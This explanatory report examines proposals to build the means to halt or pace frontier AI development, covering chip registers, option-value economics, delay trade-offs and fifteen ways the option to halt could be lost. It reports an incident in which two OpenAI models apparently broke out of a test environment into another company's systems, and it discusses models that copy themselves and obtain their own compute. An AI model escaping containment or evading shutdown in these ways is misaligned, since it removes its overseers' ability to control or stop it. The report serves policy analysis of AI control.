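# Preparing the means to halt frontier AI development before deciding whether to use them

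## What does it mean to prepare a halt without ordering one?

To prepare a halt, governments put in place the laws, records and technical means to stop the building of the most capable AI models, but don't yet order a stop. Supporters of this approach include researchers, lawmakers and, since July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies. They want the preparation to start now and leave open whether anyone should ever give the order. Many of them fear that without preparation, a halt will stop being an option.

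### Models, training and chips

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the leading versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, and the work of building them. A model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, which are set by training. During training, the developer's software feeds in text or other data, measures the error in the model's output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the trained model, for instance to answer a question. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do this, even without the developer's consent.

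Developers measure compute, the amount of calculation a job takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six FLOP per weight for each fragment of training text. A model with a trillion weights and ten trillion fragments of text then needs 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One specialised AI chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 4,800 years. Twenty thousand of them would take about three months if they could constantly exchange results, which is why developers put them in large data centres with fast links and enough power to run them.

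Most proposals for a halt start from this dependence on chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that rival states can probably see a good deal of each other's frontier projects as long as training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) is more pessimistic, saying that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos because the inputs are general-purpose. Both points can hold, because a cluster of twenty thousand chips is hard to miss, but an outsider cannot easily tell what it is computing, since the same chips are also used for inference.

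A stop to training also has limits that preparation cannot remove. It leaves existing models running, and it cannot recall weights that developers have already published. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance with weights that anyone can download, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Existing models also help to build the next ones. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. This is an early form of automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Most of that work is inference, so a rule that covered only training runs would not cover most of it.

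### Four positions

Here, a halt means stopping some or all frontier training for a set time or until certain conditions hold. A pause is a temporary halt, and pacing means deliberately slowing development without stopping it. People disagree about whether to prepare the means to carry out these measures and about when to decide whether to use them, which leads to four positions.

Some people want to halt frontier AI development now because they think the danger is already clear enough and the rules and institutions can be set up during the halt.

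Others want to decide in advance, with a halt that starts automatically once a stated condition is met. That way, nobody has to summon the courage to order one during a crisis. AI companies have made promises of this kind about themselves. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that OpenAI's safety policy has a "critical" risk tier at which the company pledged to pause development until it has better controls. But whoever wrote such a rule can rewrite it. In July 2026 a panel of reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at set danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Someone must also judge whether the condition has been met. That same month OpenAI disclosed that two of its models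 had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Several outside experts told Nolan's magazine, *Fortune*, that this may have crossed the "critical" line, but OpenAI did not confirm it.

Preparing a halt without ordering one means developing the ability to halt frontier AI development now and deciding later whether to use it. There is no sharp line between this and an automatic halt, because a prepared halt needs some agreed idea of what would justify using it, and a legislature could make that binding. The two differ in how much is left to judgement when a halt might be needed.

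The last option is to build no means of halting development. Nobody in Axios' July 2026 map of the rival camps says this outright, but Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg come closest. Both see the main danger as a few gatekeepers controlling AI, and both want powerful models to spread. To them, a brake strong enough to stop every developer looks like another gatekeeper. Separately, American companies and officials fear that slowing down would give China the lead, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. That is a strong argument against the United States braking alone, but a much weaker one against working out how several countries might brake together.

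### From a pause to an option

The best-known call for a halt belongs to the first camp. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would then check. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May and more than 30,000 a year after publication, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter*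 (2024).

No major developer followed the letter. Six months later, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described work as "still charging ahead", and after a year the Future of Life Institute itself acknowledged in its newsletter that no pause had happened. The signatories wanted new regulators and the tracking of large pools of compute, but they wanted the pause first, so they were asking for a verifiable stop when nobody had a way to verify one. That may not fully explain why developers kept going, since a company that sees no danger has no reason to stop even if it can check on its rivals.

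In May 2025, Barnett and Scher proposed building the means to halt frontier AI development before deciding whether to use them. They define an "Off Switch" as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down sufficiently dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, if and when people judge it necessary. They use "Halt" to mean a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, possibly for decades, until the field has good grounds to think it can continue safely. They acknowledge that the political will for a Halt does not exist, so their "main ask" is that humanity keep the option open. They stress that building the capacity does not commit anyone to an immediate shutdown or to a particular estimate of the risk.

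The Off Switch has to allow both a fast response to an acute danger, such as a reckless project or an AI system that has escaped its operators, and a stop that lasts for years. Barnett and Scher think many people would support a fast response, but that it is not enough. They also argue that the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities, which gives people who doubt that AI will escape control a reason to want it. They concede that an Off Switch could serve authoritarian ends, and propose careful design and multilateral enforcement to guard against this.

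In 2025 the proposal was a goal without a design, since the "detailed design of the Off Switch" was still on their list of open research questions. They also want a halt eventually, and call it the most credible path to avoiding human extinction, so a sceptic may suspect that the Off Switch is simply their halt introduced in stages. That is a fair suspicion about their motives, but it doesn't weaken the argument for having the option, which people with quite different motives were making by the next summer.

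On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a coordinated pause mechanism. Favaro and Clark wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development, and that Anthropic would expect to join if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They saw little value in one company stopping alone, which it could do immediately but which would mostly change who is in the lead.

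### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It consists of two paragraphs of reasons and one request. The signatories say that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that nothing guarantees it will. They say the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. They find it hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but see "a real risk" that capabilities will outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems.

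In the second paragraph, the signatories say that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, work on security and improve oversight. But every company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no tools for pacing the whole frontier on purpose. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They present this request as an extension of existing work to monitor model releases.

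They do not specify a tool, a trigger or who would decide, and the words "halt", "pause" and "extinction" do not appear. Most importantly, they do not ask anyone to slow down now. ABC11's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), is wrong on this point. Stan (2026) correctly writes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that "It is not a call to stop."

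The signatories at the top of the list include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines (Jakub Pachocki, Shengjia Zhao and John Schulman), and Google's vice-president for AI safety, Anca Dragan. Two Google researchers, Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, had also signed the 2023 letter. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, a copy of the first day's list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Of all the signatures, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

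The number of signatories rose from 1,134 on 28 July to 1,171 the next day, according to a copy of the statement's page, and to 1,273 on 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). They are a small minority of their companies' staff. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed. The Google DeepMind figure is probably too high, since some of the Google signatories work in other parts of the company. Thezvi also notes that SpaceX, home of the AI developer xAI, is conspicuously absent.

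OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that AI progress may at some point become so fast that the world will need to pace it, and that it hopes to contribute to work led by the US government, alongside other labs and the open-source community. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. He wants government to be responsible for both the tools and the decision, according to Axios. Anthropic said it supported the petition and cited its own research from June as showing the need for such tools.

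### Why people who disagree could sign

Signatories' comments in akrolsmir's copy range widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta expects things will most likely turn out well. Danny Sawyer of Google believes careless pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic calls the industry's whole project "insane and suicidal".

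People who disagree about whether a slowdown will be needed can still agree that, if one ever proves necessary, someone should know how to carry it out. A person who puts the chance of needing one at 5% can accept that as readily as a person who puts it at 90%, as long as the preparation seems cheap and safe enough. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, writes that pacing is heavy-handed and may never be needed, but that building the capacity for it is a separate matter from deciding to use it.

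Thezvi credits three drafting choices with attracting a wider range of signatories. The text separates groundwork from action, says "pace" where earlier campaigners wrote "pause", and doesn't spell out the full scale of the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI found the result too soft. Because the signatories are so varied, their signatures are good evidence that many insiders want the option but poor evidence of when they would use it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Some others plainly do. David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, is afraid of every path he can see that lacks a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

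### What readiness consists of

Neither the signatories nor the two companies have said what the tools would be. The list below follows from what a halt order would have to achieve. Favaro and Clark name several of the same items as conditions for a credible pause.

- Records of chips: an official register of who holds AI chips, how many and where, because a government cannot stop training that it does not know about.
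- Means of stopping: a tested way to end a training run and keep it from resuming, whether through the developer, the data centre or the chips themselves.
- Legal power: a law that settles who may order a halt, whom the order binds and how long it lasts.
- Triggers: the events or measurements that allow an order, or require one.
- Verification: a way for companies and states to check that the others have really stopped.
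- A way to restart: conditions for lifting the halt, and someone with the authority to decide that developers have met them.

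## Why pay for a halt that may never be used?

Chip records, stop mechanisms and emergency laws cost money as soon as work on them starts, and the halt they are meant for may never happen. Supporters justify the expense by option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists developed this idea for decisions about land and factories decades before anyone applied it to AI.

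### Keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, studied irreversible decisions, such as developing wild land. Suppose a valley is worth 40 if left alone. A dam there is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and the planner will know which by next year. A planner who only compares averages builds now, because the dam's average value of 50 is more than 40. A planner who waits builds if the dam proves to be worth 100 and otherwise keeps the valley, which is worth 70 on average. The difference of 20 is the option value. But the dam earns nothing while the planner waits, so building at once is still right if a year of the dam is worth over 20 more than a year of the untouched valley.

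Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form:

Option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E means the average over everything that might happen, and "develop" and "preserve" are the later benefits of each choice. The result is never negative, because choosing after the news arrives cannot do worse on average than choosing before it. It also doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk.

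Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can build a factory now or next year holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. Fisher showed that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. In both, the option has value only if the decision-maker learns by waiting and can still act on what they learn.

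An option to halt AI development therefore has value under four conditions: the danger is uncertain, people expect to learn more about it, going ahead would be irreversible, and the halt would work if someone ordered it. Frontier AI plausibly meets the first three. Informed people disagree widely about the danger, each new model brings evidence, and nobody can recall published weights. The fourth is doubtful. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how firms adopt AI, cites the management scholars Adner and Levinthal, who warn that a sequence of decisions is an option only if the holder also has a credible right to act, limited losses and a real decision to make later.

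A planner who leaves the valley alone can still build the dam next year without having done anything to keep that choice, but a government that leaves AI companies alone may find next year that it has no way of stopping them. The government acquires the option of a halt by preparing for one, and uses that option only if it orders the halt.

Option theory does not always favour caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, where people discover what a technology does by scaling it up. A halt stops learning by doing, which is a reason to keep building while preparing one. But scaling up is irreversible in their model, so restraint today also preserves the value of being able to stop tomorrow. A government that lets development run at full speed while it prepares a halt loses some of that value. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove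 that, within their model, the best worst-case results come from capping how far the technology can grow in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives, which is closer to pacing than to a prepared halt.

The OECD points out in its account of option value that spending on policy can be irreversible too. A government that pays for special monitoring equipment cannot get the money back if the danger fades. Option value can therefore also be a reason to delay preparing for a halt, unless preparing takes so long that a government that waited for better evidence would be ready too late.

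### A worked example

A simple formula shows what has to be true for readiness to pay:

Value = p·q·L − K − (1 − p)·f·W

- p is the chance that a halt will be needed.
- q is how much readiness raises the chance that the halt succeeds, compared with one improvised in a crisis.
- L is the loss that a successful halt avoids, after subtracting the cost of the halt itself.
- K is the cost of readiness.
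- f is the chance that someone uses the machinery wrongly when no halt is needed, and W is the cost if they do.

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose p is 5%, q is 20 percentage points and L is 100. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.20 × 100 = 1. If f is 10% and W is 5, the expected harm from wrongful use is 0.95 × 0.10 × 5 = 0.475. Readiness is then worthwhile if K is below 0.525, or about half a percent of the loss it is meant to avoid.

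| Change to the example | Readiness pays if K is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.525 |
| q falls from 20 to 10 points | 0.025 |
| q falls from 20 to 5 points | never pays |
| p falls from 5% to 1% | never pays |
| p rises from 5% to 20% | 3.6 |
| f falls from 10% to 1% | 0.95 |
| f rises from 10% to 30% | never pays |

The result depends most on whether the machinery works better than improvisation. Even if readiness were free, q would have to exceed the odds against needing a halt, multiplied by f and by W/L. In the example, that threshold is 19 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 9.5 percentage points. It is almost 50 points for someone who puts p at 1%, and below a tenth of a point for someone who puts p at 90%. So the less likely someone thinks it is that a halt will be needed, the more evidence they should demand that the machinery works and is hard to misuse. Nobody has measured q for frontier AI.

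Human extinction would be an enormous loss, but a large L is enough to justify building the machinery only if W stays small or the machinery is very unlikely to cause a wrongful halt. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much a benevolent planner would pay to avoid an AI catastrophe, and finds the answer extremely sensitive to how much humanity dislikes risk. Even its more conservative settings imply that society spends too little on AI safety. But a wrongful halt could also do great harm if it delayed cures for common diseases by years. Multiplying both L and W by ten leaves every "never pays" in the table unchanged.

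### "Radical optionality"

The fullest argument for buying options of this kind comes from two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make four assumptions:

- AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good or harm will come of it, or how best to govern it.
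- Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such military importance.
- The capacity to oversee it takes years to build.

If a government could hire experts, write rules and set up secure testing within a month, it could put off preparing until the danger was clear. Winter and Bullock think that by that point it will probably be too late for a measured response.

Most of their policies give governments information and people who can use it. AI companies would report safety test results to a federal agency, publish their safety plans and let auditors check compliance. The law would protect employees who report a serious danger, even when their employer has broken no law. Governments would test models themselves, set security standards to stop foreign states from stealing model weights, and keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies.

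Winter and Bullock also want rules that officials can update quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They would let an agency define "frontier model", so that correcting a threshold like this wouldn't require a new law. They would also keep Congress from overriding state AI laws before it has decided on a federal rule.

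Winter and Bullock say these policies would put only a "negligible" burden on companies and innovation. The Biden administration's proposed reporting rule, for example, would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Taxpayers would bear the main cost, and Winter and Bullock set almost no limit on it. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is still worth the money many times over if it has a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history. In the formula, they let L outweigh K, which is reasonable as long as the measures carry little risk of wrongful use.

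Winter and Bullock keep that risk low by leaving out the most dangerous powers. *Radical Optionality* (2026), LawAI's announcement of their essay, lists "legal authorities" among the things to build, but the essay deliberately leaves out a major expansion of emergency powers because governments could abuse them. It also rejects an international treaty banning frontier development and a moratorium on building data centres, both of which Winter and Bullock consider bad policy with no realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. They ask people who want such measures to support the lighter ones in the meantime.

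Their claim about small burdens therefore covers only part of what a halt needs. Emailing a report is much less demanding than keeping chips in monitored data centres or building in functions that can limit their use. Some pacing proposals would reach further into a company's work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes several options from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One would reserve at least 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Another would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. To enforce the first, a regulator would have to see how a company classifies its computing work.

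*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further still, proposing limits on computing power and on research into better algorithms. It argues against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so the evidence that would justify a halt might come only after a dangerous system exists. Option value depends on learning more before deciding, and if this argument is right, that learning may come too late to use.

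Radical optionality has a low K and a low f, but its q may also be low. A government with good reports and expert staff would know sooner that it needed a halt and would make fewer mistakes in ordering one. It would still lack a tested way to carry out the halt. The essay makes a good case for building the cheap parts of readiness, but it does not show that the rest would be cheap.

### Does readiness help whatever happens?

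Winter and Bullock say their approach promises to work well in a wide variety of futures. Bullock (2026) restated the case in July, calling the approach better than the status quo under most worldviews. If the claim also held for the means of halting, p could cover many dangers at once, and readiness would be much easier to justify. But the claim is stronger for some dangers than for others.

Misuse means using AI to do harm, for example to build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Reporting and testing clearly help against misuse. Winter and Bullock cite Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal. A halt to training would help less, because it would only keep criminals from getting stronger models than they already have.

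A halt is best suited to the danger of losing control to a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The time gained can go into making the next system safer before anyone builds it.

Preparation is harder to justify for wartime, because the parts that depend on cooperation may be lost just when countries have most reason to race. A government at war is unlikely to stop its own frontier work, and an agreement that relies on foreign inspectors fails once a country expels them. But protecting model weights from theft becomes more valuable in a war, and officials who understand AI are less likely to misread what a rival is doing.

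Winter and Bullock concede that their policies would be mostly redundant if AI progress levels off. A prepared halt would be worse than redundant in that case, because the means to impose it would still exist and someone could misuse them. This is a reason to have the powers expire on a set date unless legislators renew them.

Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, gives a similar warning in a 2026 essay on restraining AI capabilities. He guesses that other dangers from AI strengthen the overall case for restraint, but he tells people worried about alignment not to assume that restraint helps with all of those dangers. His main example is concentrated power, which some ways of enforcing a halt could make worse. Information, expert staff and secure weights are useful in most of these futures, while the ability to stop training is useful mainly against loss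 of control. The broad claim is therefore most convincing for the cheapest parts of readiness.

### What is a delay worth?

Even a halt that works perfectly delays the benefits of AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how much delay would be good for people alive today. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. With a safe superintelligence, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives a longer expected life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97%.

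The choice is seldom now or never, so Bostrom also works out the best time to launch if safety research keeps lowering the risk:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

In this formula, t* is the best delay in years, p₀ is the risk of catastrophe at the start (not the p of the worked example), and r is how fast that risk falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ after it. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a fifth each year. With Bostrom's death rates, the formula gives a delay of about seven years, with the risk at launch just under 10%. If the risk starts at 5% instead, the formula gives no delay. A long wait is not worthwhile if the risk falls very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is at most a few years.

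Carlsmith accepts the trade-off but thinks it leaves room for "at least a few years of delay", and possibly much longer. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year (60 million of 8 billion). He puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at 0.1%. Even if a safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths and catastrophes, another year of delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks delay could easily achieve this for some years, though maybe not for decades.

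He also thinks Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5% is too high. Bostrom gets it by spreading deaths evenly over 40 years. But Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the world's population a year, which is the more relevant rate for a short delay. With a rate of 0.75% in Bostrom's formula, the best delay in the example grows from about seven years to almost thirteen. The true answer lies between the two, because the death rate of people alive today would rise as they aged during such a long wait.

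The deeper disagreement is about how much future generations count. Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* leaves them out, and Carlsmith calls ignoring them "a morally glaring omission". If they count heavily, the 0.1% matters more than the 0.75%, and a much smaller yearly gain in safety justifies waiting. Bostrom told critics on the website LessWrong that he wouldn't endorse the paper's perspective all things considered, and that he sees it as one part of a fuller view.

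For this reason, Carlsmith favors "building the brakes", his term for giving humanity the option to restrain AI development in case stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. He considers the case for this quite strong in an ideal world, where a halt binds everyone and starts and ends for good reasons. He is much less sure about real halts, which might fail or give authoritarian states an advantage. He also disagrees with campaigners who would lift a halt only after something close to proof of safety, because people face other dangers while they wait.

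Both calculations assume that time makes AI safer, but nobody knows how much a month of research improves safety. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this effect using the AI Futures Project's judgements instead of measured values. In the model, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe over the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk under a ceiling without delaying any step by more than a year, because by then a rival might catch up. Meeting the ceiling takes at least 17 months of work with all the company's compute devoted to safety research. If that research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

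A company in this model can do much better by first putting all its compute into safety research and then resuming development along its original path. Its compute keeps growing, so it can follow that path with a smaller share and use the rest for more safety work. In one version, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if the research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet both limits. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The L in the worked example therefore depends partly on what people do during a halt. If developers only wait, the danger may be almost the same when they resume.

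Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive once the dangerous system exists and researchers can test it directly, so he favours moving fast until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. In one version of his model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers learn about it from imperfect tests. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and hold back if they don't, rather than fix a launch date in advance. Bostrom adds that testing is of little value unless the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

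In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom attacks Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". But Bostrom's closing advice includes being "prepared to possibly slow down" near the end of development. So even someone who wants to reach powerful AI quickly has a reason to want a way to slow down, and it would have to work when developers have the most to gain by continuing.

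## When would it become too late to halt?

Governments can lose the option to halt frontier AI development before they ever use it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how that could happen. Barnett, who co-wrote MIRI's Off Switch proposal, says governments keep the option if they could still impose sufficient restrictions once they came to see further frontier development as unacceptably risky.

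Barnett assumes a regime like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. States would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of compute and restrict research that would weaken the ban. They would gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and check that other states were doing the same. People could keep using existing models.

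### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett describes 15 ways a regime for halting frontier AI development could become unworkable or far more costly, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | What goes wrong | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments cannot find existing chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | Governments cannot track newly made chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | Developers get around chip monitoring | Possible |
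| Thresholds | Developers spread training over many small sites | Difficult |
| Thresholds | Better algorithms lower the compute needed | Almost impossible |
| Thresholds | New methods, or running models for longer, replace training compute | Almost impossible |
| Thresholds | Restrictions on AI research fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Its weights leak, or the developer publishes them | Almost impossible |
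| Dangerous models | A model that can operate without people gets loose | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society depends on AI, or the public wants more of it | Difficult |
| Politics | AI companies gain political power | Possible |
| Politics | States refuse international inspection | Possible |
| Politics | States are unwilling to punish violations | Possible |
| Politics | AI development spreads to more countries, or the US and China go to war | Difficult |

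The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and they leave out how long a reversal would take. A government can drop its objection to inspectors, but if that takes ten years, something irreversible may happen first.

Governments lose sight of existing chips gradually. Smugglers move some without records, and states that expect a ban may stockpile others. A government that later wants to gather the chips won't know where to look, and even if it finds all of its own, it cannot easily prove this to a rival. Most AI computing power still sits in relatively few large data centres, but the danger depends on how many chips are missing, even if they are a small share of the total. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Sevilla, 2025) estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) in late 2025. Losing track of 1% would leave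 the equivalent of 157,000 H100s unaccounted for, and 20,000 can train a very large model in three months.

Failed monitoring is easier to repair, because states could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. But existing models could then no longer run on those chips, so the halt would become much more expensive.

A halt becomes politically harder as companies, armies and households come to depend on AI. Investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. A halt would cause immediate, visible losses, but people wouldn't see the disaster it prevented. Barnett hopes to reduce those losses by letting people keep the models they have, which only works if those models are safe enough to leave running.

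### Why training is easier to restrain than inference

A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. A government can concentrate on a few very large sites to stop training, but to stop people running a model, it may have to watch every small cluster that could hold a copy.

For this reason Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model. He defines the term broadly to include models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to build such a model, and models that could be modified to do either.

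If a developer trained such a model, became alarmed and deleted it, other governments would need proof that no copy survived. But training normally puts copies of the weights on many chips, and developers save further copies along the way. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Tamper-proof logs would help, but someone might still extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips. The developer has the best access and perhaps the strongest motive to keep a copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a similar limit in removing training data from a model, where erasing records from one store does not prove that they are gone from backups, caches and saved versions.

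Once a dangerous model exists, governments would at least have to monitor the developer's inference, and even that might start too late to catch a stolen copy. If the weights become public, Barnett thinks stopping people from running them could be effectively impossible. A model able to copy itself to new servers and obtain its own computing power would be even harder to stop. He cites a RAND report that considers disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet, and warns that even these might not be enough.

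### How a compute threshold erodes

A compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithmic progress (improvement in methods) lowers the compute needed for a given capability. If that requirement falls to a third each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

The time this takes to defeat a threshold is:

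Years = ln(gap) / ln(yearly improvement)

A dangerous capability might today need 100 times the compute that the rules permit. If progress cuts that requirement by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could train the dangerous model without breaking the rules after ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years. If progress cuts it by a factor of 60 each year, this would take about 1.1 years.

Governments could lower the threshold, but they would have to find much smaller projects. MIRI's proposed agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. The last column below shows how long it would take for 16 H100s to be able to do in three months what 20,000 do now, if progress continued at the same rate.

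| Yearly improvement | Years to close a 100-fold gap | Years until 16 chips replace 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 20 times | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Researchers disagree about which row is right. Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collected the published estimates and found error ranges from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The estimates vary this much partly because developers often keep their training compute secret, and because models soon score too well on a given test for it to track progress over many years.

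The estimates also measure different things. The familiar figure of 3 times a year is for 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that the cost of running open models fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, after removing the effect of better hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale and estimates 6 times a year, but this ranges from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models is used for calibration.

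The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025). Scher, a colleague of Barnett's at MIRI, looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and tracked the least compute any of them had used to reach each of a series of test scores. The median improvement was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and an average using his own weights was 57-fold. Rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold, which a critic on LessWrong took as a sign that the method was unreliable. But the critic's own forecast for one such score was a 13-fold reduction over the next year, not far from Scher's overall guess of 20-fold.

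Scher measures catch-up, or the resources developers need to match a capability that someone has already reached. These developers can use the stronger model to generate training data for a smaller one, and they know that the goal is achievable. A halt before anyone built a dangerous model would deny them both advantages. The catch-up rate therefore applies better to a late halt than to an early one, and Barnett's upper figure of 60 probably overstates how fast a threshold would erode if governments acted in time.

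The effect of scale is another reason to expect slower erosion during a halt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new methods by training small models and found that the savings grow with the size of the run. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the factor is over 20,000. If much of the measured progress came from making runs bigger, progress should slow when governments stop runs from growing.

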